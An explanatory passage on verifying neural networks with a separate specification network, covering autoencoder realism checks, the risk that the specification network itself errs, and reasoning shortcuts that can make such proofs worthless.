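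For the second property, the specification network was an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then tries to reconstruct it. A picture counted as realistic if the reconstruction was close to the original. Xie and colleagues found that adding this condition made the counterexamples for digits, which had looked like random noise, much more informative. The condition is another way to avoid unrealistic counterexamples, which also affect fairness checks.

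The proof depends on the specification network being right. If $g$ misses stop signs covered in snow, $f$ can fail to brake for them and still pass verification. If $g$ detects a stop sign where there is none, the solver may report a counterexample even though $f$ was right not to brake. Someone has to look at the picture to decide which network is wrong.

Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing organisations, such as Germany's TÜV, could provide specification networks.

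Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2025 review that reasoning shortcuts can make these proofs worthless. Suppose $g$ is the network that classifies pedestrians as red lights. A proof that the car stops whenever $g$ detects a pedestrian would cover none of the pictures that contain pedestrians. A developer therefore has to test the specification network $g$ on labelled pictures before relying on the proof, and that test covers only a sample of inputs.
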